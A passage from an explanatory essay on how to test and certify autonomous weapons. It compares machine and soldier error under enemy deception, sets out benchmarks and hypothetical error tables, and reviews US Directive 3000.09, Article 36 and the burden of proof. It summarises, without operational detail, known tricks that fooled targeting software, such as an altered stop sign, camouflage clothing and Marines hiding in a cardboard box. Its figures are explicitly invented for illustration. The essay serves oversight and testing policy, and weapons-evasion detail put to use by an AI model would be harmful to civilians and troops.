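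### Would the same tricks fool people?

None of the trials above reports how often human observers erred on the scenes that fooled the software. This objection centres on whether soldiers resist deception better than machines, which seems to be largely unmeasured.

Researchers often assume that countermeasures that fool software would not fool a person. DARPA (2019) introduced its GARD program with a well-known example of a stop sign altered so that software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, and stated that a person would have no trouble reading the sign. That is plausible for a road sign in daylight, but it is weaker evidence about a soldier with a few seconds to study a vehicle through smoke.

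Yan and colleagues wanted their clothing to fool people as well as software. They report, as evidence that it looked natural, that designing for a natural look raised its colour similarity to the surroundings from 64 to 75 per cent, but they don't report asking anyone to find the wearer. Xie and colleagues did recruit 200 people to study how conspicuous their umbrella was. Their study is relevant to carrying one unnoticed, but it doesn't show whether a human pilot would have flown too close.

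RAND's experiments with sound come closer to comparing humans with machines. Software that recognised speakers by their voices was right 82 per cent of the time on ordinary recordings and 32 per cent on recordings of slightly lower quality. Zhang and colleagues say that the human ear can't notice the difference. If so, a change that would hardly affect a person can make a machine much less accurate. But they report no listening test, and recognising a voice is very different from choosing a target.

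Some tricks would probably fool both people and software. Zhang and colleagues note that false radar signals could conceal objects from human analysts as well as software, so an enemy able to send them would have no reason to fool only the software. Others should work better on people. Green paint, for example, may hide a warm engine from a soldier's eyes but not from a thermal camera.

A fair experiment could give two red teams the same time and money, one to study the soldiers and the other to study the machine, and then try both sets of tricks on both the soldiers and the machine. Showing people only the pictures that fooled a machine would bias the comparison against the machine, because those pictures were chosen for its weaknesses.

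| Tricks designed to fool | Soldiers who err | Machines that err |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 30% | 20% |
| Machines | 10% | 60% |

An enemy who knew that it faced soldiers would use the first set, so the fair comparison is between the soldiers' 30 per cent and the machine's 60 per cent. On that comparison the machine errs twice as often. Using only the second set for both would make it six times as often. Published attacks on software supply evidence mainly for the bottom right-hand figure. The experiment should also count attacks on civilians and friendly troops separately from missed targets, since a machine could often miss hidden targets yet rarely be provoked into attacking the wrong people.

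### How quickly each side recovers

An attacker that is easy to fool once may still do well if it learns quickly. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem with radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever reacted faster. They estimate that developing a software patch or new tactics takes days to weeks. Sending out the patch then takes hours, while training people in the new tactics takes weeks.

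This gives machines an advantage once somebody has spotted the trick. Spotting it may take much longer, and RAND describes the time needed as highly variable and partly a matter of luck. Decoys are easier to discover than successful disguises, which leave nothing to notice, and RAND points out that decoys also supply examples for retraining. But when the object mistaken for a target is a bus full of civilians, those examples come from wrongful killings. A drone that destroys itself on impact can't look at what it hit, while a soldier on the ground often can.

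Using the earlier invented figures, staging an encounter raises the machine's error rate by 59 percentage points and the soldiers' by 8. If a new trick works until the army corrects for it, then

extra wrongful attacks = staged encounters per day × rise in error rate × days until correction

If the enemy stages the same number of encounters per day for the machine and the soldiers, the machine causes fewer extra wrongful attacks only if its army corrects it in less than 8/59 of the time it takes to correct the soldiers. If correcting the soldiers takes 30 days, the army has about four days to notice the trick and correct the machine. That might be possible with good monitoring and a patch ready in two days, but not if the patch alone took a week.

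Armies could prepare replacement programs in advance, but this can make the software easier to fool. RAND tested dividing the training data among three programs and keeping two in reserve, in case an enemy stole the details of the first. Because each program was trained on less data, an attacker who knew nothing about it could reduce its accuracy to 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for one program trained on all the data. Scrambling the pictures before the software processed them made attacks much less effective, but it also cut the software's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent.

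Retraining can work well when the enemy keeps using the same countermeasure, as the test with radar reflectors showed. It helps less when the enemy keeps finding new ones. The Marines found several ways past DARPA's robot in a single day, and teaching the software to recognise cardboard boxes would not necessarily have helped it detect the man disguised as a tree.

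## Which benchmark a weapon should have to meet

Testing can't show whether an army may use a weapon until someone decides what counts as passing. Possible benchmarks include the average soldier, the reasonable commander of international humanitarian law, the best available human-machine team, a fixed tolerance for error, performance against a determined opposing team, and a cap on the harm a weapon can do before a person stops it. The same weapon can meet some of these benchmarks and fail others.

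The hypothetical machine from the break-even example wrongly attacks someone or something in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters and 60 per cent of those an enemy has staged to mislead it. Soldiers working alone make this mistake in 4 per cent of ordinary encounters and 12 per cent of staged ones. A hypothetical human-machine team makes it in 0.8 and 10 per cent, respectively.

| Standard | What the machine must do | Result |
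|---|---|---|
| Average soldier, ordinary trials | Err in no more than 4% | Passes with 1% |
| Average soldier, in a war with deception | Err no more often than soldiers facing the same share of staged encounters | Passes only while that share is below about 5.9% |
| Reasonable commander | Be a weapon that a reasonable officer would launch, knowing what this one knows | No numerical answer |
| Best available team | Err no more often than the team | Fails at every share |
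| Fixed tolerance of 2% | Err in no more than 2% of all encounters | Passes only while the staged share is below about 1.7% |
| Opposing team | Err in no more than the soldiers' 12% of staged encounters | Fails with 60% |
| Cap of five attacks before a person can stop it | Stay under the cap even if every attack is wrongful | Depends on how many the army uses and how fast it can stop them |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a quarter of the soldiers' mistakes, while a critic could truthfully warn of five times as many.

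### Soldiers and commanders

The average soldier is the easiest standard to explain. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* proposes it, and Heller's test is similar, but it compares machines with soldiers separately in each kind of combat situation.

An average can hide large differences between units, however. If half of an army's units err in 2 per cent of encounters and half in 6 per cent, the average is 4 per cent, and a machine that errs in 3 per cent meets the standard. Replacing the worse units with the machine would halve their wrongful attacks, but replacing the better ones would increase theirs by half. The fair comparison is with the soldiers the machine would replace, once they have had decent training. Whichever comparison is used, testers need an error rate for soldiers, and armies have barely begun to measure one.

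Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. They judge that decision rather than its result, so an attack may be lawful even if it kills civilians, or a crime even if it happens to miss them. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, and at least two countries' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty", but neither phrase can be converted into a percentage.

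Whether a commander can defend launching an autonomous weapon depends largely on what they know about the enemy. A commander with no reason to expect deception could launch the hypothetical weapon expecting errors in 1 per cent of encounters. If intelligence then showed that the enemy had captured one and was staging a fifth of all encounters to deceive it, the expected error rate would rise to 12.8 per cent, and launching the same weapon would be much harder to defend.

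Bo cites the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, who objects that asking whether machines "comply better" with the law wrongly equates an algorithm's output with human judgement. This is a good reason to apply the legal standard to the officer rather than the software. The software's errors should still be counted, because the officer needs to know how often they occur.

The reasonable commander is a weak standard for choosing between weapons. What seems reasonable depends partly on what other commanders do, so an error-prone weapon could come to look normal if enough armies bought it. Field trials also can't measure reasonableness. The closest test would be to give officers the weapon's trial results and a realistic mission, ask whether they would launch it, and have independent lawyers review their answers.

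### The best available team

Scharre's argument for centaurs, or human-machine teams, implies a stricter standard, under which an autonomous weapon must do better than people using the same sensors and software. The invented machine fails this standard even in ordinary encounters, where it makes two more wrongful attacks per 1,000 encounters than the team does. An army might reasonably accept that small gap if the team missed many more lawful targets. In staged encounters, the gap is 500 per 1,000.

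*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) sets the benchmark at the average performance of systems with a human in the loop, such as drones. It argues that a state would be obliged to use an autonomous weapon that matched this average, partly because fewer pilots and soldiers would suffer psychological harm or bear guilt for killing. Operators' welfare is a good reason to prefer the autonomous weapon when civilians would be equally safe. But the average drone operation may be a low standard, because CNA found that American drone attacks in Afghanistan were far more likely to harm civilians than attacks by crewed aircraft.

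A team is not an available alternative when missiles reach a ship faster than anyone can approve shots, so the machine should then be compared with whatever else could protect the ship. But an army could also make a team unavailable by failing to buy jam-resistant radios or train operators, and then present the autonomous weapon as the only option. The comparison should therefore include any team the army could reasonably have built.

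An army can test this standard more easily than most because it controls the machine and the team and can send both through the same course. It has to test the whole team with ordinary operators, including tired ones and those who trust the software too much.

### A fixed tolerance for error

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) deny that autonomous weapons create the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes. They use the idea of a "tolerance level" to explain how people assign responsibility and blame when other engineered systems malfunction, and they apply the same explanation to autonomous weapons.

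For example, if a bridge is required to withstand winds of 150 kilometres an hour and collapses at 100, the builder is at fault, but if it collapses at 200, the builder met the specification and any complaint should go to whoever set the requirement.

Simpson and Müller think the crucial moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. They believe some killer robots will, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make them.

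The comparison with products is weakest on who decides how much error is acceptable. People who cross a bridge mostly belong to the public that regulates it, and they benefit from it. Civilians in a war zone often have no say in the attacking country's rules and may get nothing from the weapon. A legislature might accept a 2 per cent error rate in a foreign city that it would reject at home. One way to reveal this double standard would be to ask whether the state would use the weapon at the same setting if its own civilians lived there.

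Bo objects that states and other developers don't agree on what error rate is tolerable. She asks whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50 per cent or only at 70 per cent. She also notes that, in medicine, people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from humans. Prejudice may explain some of that difference, but in war there is a legitimate reason for it because one fault can affect a whole fleet.

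No weapon can pass this test today because no tolerance has been agreed, though that doesn't show that setting one would be a mistake. A bigger problem is that a tolerance can lead an army to choose the more dangerous option. If the enemy stages 3 per cent of encounters, the hypothetical machine errs in about 2.8 per cent of all encounters and soldiers in about 4.2 per cent. A 2 per cent tolerance for machines alone would rule out the machine and leave the army with soldiers, who would wrongly attack more people. If the tolerance applied to everyone, it would also rule out the soldiers, even if the enemy staged no encounters. The team alone would meet it, provided the enemy staged fewer than about 13 per cent of encounters.

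A tolerance for error is more useful as an outer limit than as a replacement for comparing the available methods. If every method exceeds it, the army should ask whether to attack at all.

The great practical advantage of a fixed error limit is that testers don't need to know how often soldiers err. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon errs in less than 2 per cent of encounters, they could run 149 independent trials and require no errors. The hypothetical machine, which errs in 1 per cent of encounters in ordinary conditions, would have only about a 22 per cent chance of passing. A longer test that allowed a few errors would be fairer. But the results of either test would apply only to encounters like those tested. If the enemy staged one encounter in fifty, the machine would exceed the limit.

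### Explaining the errors that remain

Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on military technology whom Bo quotes, thinks a very high success rate isn't enough by itself. He would not accept a military's assurance that its human-machine systems are right 99.9 per cent of the time if it couldn't explain how they apply the law in the remaining cases.

It matters where those errors fall. Suppose that two weapons each make ten wrongful attacks in 10,000 trial encounters. The first weapon's errors are scattered. All ten of the second weapon's errors involve farm workers carrying long tools at dusk, and the trial included only 20 such encounters, so its error rate for those workers is 50 per cent. An army that sent the second weapon to a farming district at harvest time would kill many of them, even though the weapon was right in 99.9 per cent of trial encounters overall.

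This is also unfair in Simpson and Müller's sense, because one group bears nearly all of the risk. The overall rate might fall while that group's risk rose. Testers should therefore report errors separately by group and condition, and look for patterns among the failures before anyone approves the weapon.

It is reasonable to require an army to know the conditions in which its weapon fails and to avoid using it in those conditions. Requiring a complete explanation of every error would be too strict. Soldiers often can't say why they fired, and a rule that rejected a much safer weapon because a few of its errors remained unexplained would lead to more deaths.

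Good records would help. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June 2026 would require American autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are especially valuable because they can reveal a pattern before anyone dies. But a log of what the software computed may not explain why, particularly if the software learned its rules from examples.

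### An opposing team and a cap on harm

In a red-team test, the testers give an opposing team time, money and perhaps a captured copy of the weapon, and ask the team to make it attack the wrong things. The test measures errors that an opponent can cause deliberately, which an average over ordinary encounters leaves out. A determined team could fool any soldier too, so the pass mark in the table is the soldiers' error rate against a team that has studied them.

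The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on how good the testers are. A weapon that survives a week of attacks by its manufacturer's staff may fail after a month of attacks by outsiders. Certificates should state how long the testers had, what they knew and what they were allowed to try. They should also expire, because a real enemy will keep learning.

A weapon that fails such a test can still be useful if the enemy has few chances to stage anything. An army might be justified in using the hypothetical machine for a few hours against an enemy in full retreat, but not in leaving it to guard the same crossroads for a month.

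The cap on harm comes from Scharre's concern with damage potential. In its simplest form,

greatest number of wrongful attacks = weapons active × attacks each can make before a person can stop it

The formula assumes that every attack is wrongful, so testers don't have to estimate an error rate. Suppose each machine can attack once every ten minutes. If an army uses 20 machines and takes half an hour to notice a fault and stop them, the machines could make 60 wrongful attacks. If it uses five and can stop them within ten minutes, they could make five wrongful attacks, which just meets the cap in the table.

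Testers can check most of this with a stopwatch and an inventory. They should include the time it takes to discover that something has gone wrong, which may be much longer than sending an order takes. They should also allow for the radio link failing, in which case each weapon could use all its ammunition. They need to count the people who could be killed as well as the attacks, since five bombs can kill far more civilians than 60 rifle shots.

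A cap can supplement an error rate but can't replace one, because it limits how much harm a weapon can do in a day, not how often it does harm. If a weapon killed one civilian every morning and someone stopped it each time, it would never exceed the cap.

### What the American rules require

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, includes parts of several of these standards. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The version that took effect in January 2023 requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023).

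This nearly requires an opposing team, though the words "realistic and practicable" are open to interpretation. Testers might have dismissed a cardboard box as unrealistic before the Marines used one to get past DARPA's robot.

The directive also requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or ask an operator for further input. Engineers must minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures, the two parts of Scharre's definition of risk. One senior official oversees research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive doesn't give numbers for these thresholds. Its testing rules don't require the weapon to do better than soldiers or a human-machine team.

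Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This is sensible because a patched weapon is in effect a new one. But the rule covers only modified weapons, so a new enemy countermeasure doesn't by itself require another senior review of an unmodified weapon. For unmodified weapons, officials must monitor whether changes in the operational environment call for more testing, which is a weaker safeguard.

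Some weapons are exempt from this senior review but must still meet the testing requirements. They include semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised autonomous weapons that target objects rather than people to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. A quicker route has good reasons behind it in these cases, because a crew under missile attack may have no better option. But the exemption could cover a system like the Patriot, whose shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 were among the worst failures of a defensive weapon.

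The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is another weak point. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" chosen by an operator, such as a formation of tanks. In its example, a drone swarm sets out to attack a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator has still chosen the targets. A developer who stretched the category could avoid the senior review for a weapon that does much of the target selection itself.

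Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. The rules also allow waivers, which Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit. The review also noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been active in drone attacks. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give its reason and expected duration.

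The 2023 version of the directive was still in force when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI and national security, on 5 June 2026. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security discussed it. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. It doesn't bar testing against adaptive adversaries, but it also calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a long trial against a hostile team could look like one.

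Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned in a letter whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. His letter adds a reason for an enemy to provoke mistakes. If American forces might lose their bases or overflight rights in another country after an incident, an enemy has more to gain by manipulating hastily fielded weapons into causing one. A single staged error could then do much more harm than the number of deaths suggests.

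The Senate committee's draft would put the requirement to test against adaptive adversaries into law, so the Pentagon couldn't remove it by rewriting a directive. It would also require ways for people to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The Arms Control Association notes that the testing office responsible for checking these requirements faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Good red teams are expensive, and without enough staff to carry out the tests, weapons might be certified on too little evidence.

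### Legal reviews, the Red Cross and Geneva

Outside the United States, the main binding check is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't joined the Protocol but carries out its own reviews.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or an error rate, so each state decides what evidence its reviewers need and what standard the weapon must meet. Some specialists think a machine should at least match a trained human operator, while others would base the required reliability on the harm a failure could cause. Reviewers usually consider the weapon itself, such as whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For an autonomous weapon, they must also consider the rules on choosing targets, because the machine helps choose them.

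A weapon that keeps learning after deployment is much harder to review, because reviewers can't anticipate everything it will encounter or how it will change in response. Some lawyers therefore propose repeating the review in the field. That would be better than relying on an outdated certificate, but the weapon may change and attack the wrong people before the next review. A simpler solution is to switch off learning during operations and treat each update as a modification that needs testing.

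The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply even to a weapon with an excellent error rate. This will seem too rigid to anyone who believes machines may one day recognise surrender better than frightened soldiers. But the rule has a practical advantage, because inspectors can check whether a weapon's target profiles include people much more easily than they can measure its errors in a future war.

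The Geneva draft of July 2026 would have required predictability by prohibiting the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. Predictability differs from accuracy. A crude weapon that always attacks anything emitting a certain radar signal is predictable even where that signal is a poor guide to what is military, and a commander can plan around its errors by keeping it away from civilian radars. A sophisticated weapon may make fewer errors but make them in places nobody expects.

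### Who has to prove it

Whoever bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and evidence about autonomous weapons usually is. In a hypothetical trial, soldiers and a machine each face 100 encounters, and the soldiers make four wrongful attacks while the machine makes one. If the machine were no better than the soldiers, chance alone would divide the five errors at least this favourably for it about 18 per cent of the time. On this evidence, the state may use the machine if critics have to prove that it is worse, but must keep testing if the state has to prove that it is better.

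*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* places the burden on opponents of a ban to show that the weapons can comply with the laws of war, and on supporters to make the case for any other reason to prohibit them. This division is sensible for moral objections such as disrespect for the dead, which no test could confirm or refute. It works less well for empirical worries such as accidental escalation, because armed forces hold most of the evidence about how their weapons would interact.

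Heller argues that the state should have to prove legal compliance, and the best practical reason to agree is that the state controls the evidence. The army has the weapon, the test results and the combat records, and it can keep all of them secret. The civilians at risk can't test the weapon themselves. If the army didn't have to prove compliance, it would also have less reason to look for faults.

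Defenders can fairly reply that if the machine is better than soldiers, delaying its use for testing means soldiers will kill people it would not have killed. But an army can test the machine without letting it fire. Giving soldiers the software's warnings in the meantime may save many of the same lives.

The burden of proof should also continue after approval. Proof that a weapon is safe against the tricks known at the time doesn't show that it is safe against later ones, so a state should have to withdraw the weapon when new failures cast serious doubt on the original evidence.

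### A ship at sea and a crowded street

The same error rate can lead to very different numbers of wrongful attacks in different places. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weapon wrongly attacks 1 per cent of the civilian vessels or people it examines. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.1 if it examines ten civilian vessels in a declared zone at sea, and 20 if it examines 2,000 passers-by in a busy street.

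The weapon would need an error rate of 0.005 per cent, 200 times lower than 1 per cent, to reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks in the street to 0.1. It would take 299 error-free trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon errs less than 1 per cent of the time, and about 60,000 to show that it errs less than 0.005 per cent of the time. Those 60,000 trials would have to include children, wounded fighters and people trying to surrender.

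Counting attacks understates the danger at sea, because one mistake there can sink a ferry. If each vessel carried 50 people and every attack killed everyone aboard, the expected number of deaths would be 5 at sea and 20 in the street. A weapon for use at sea therefore needs both a low error rate and a strict limit on the size and type of vessel it may attack.

For a gun that defends a warship against missiles, the relevant alternative is often a slower human crew or no defence. The gun targets objects, and sailors can watch it and physically disable it if it goes wrong. It should still be tested against a team that tries to fool it, since an enemy might try to make it fire on an airliner or a friendly jet. But a state could realistically produce evidence of how the gun compares with the crew, and performing modestly better might be enough to justify using it.

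In a crowded street, a human-machine team is usually available, because people on foot move slowly enough for someone to approve each shot. An autonomous weapon would have to outperform that team, even against opponents who could use the crowd to provoke errors. It would also have to judge who was surrendering or wounded, which no public test has shown that machines can do as well as soldiers. Even if it met this benchmark, the ICRC's rule would forbid it. A state that rejected that rule would need tens of thousands of realistic trials to show that its weapon met the benchmark, and might have to repeat many of them whenever the enemy changed its methods.
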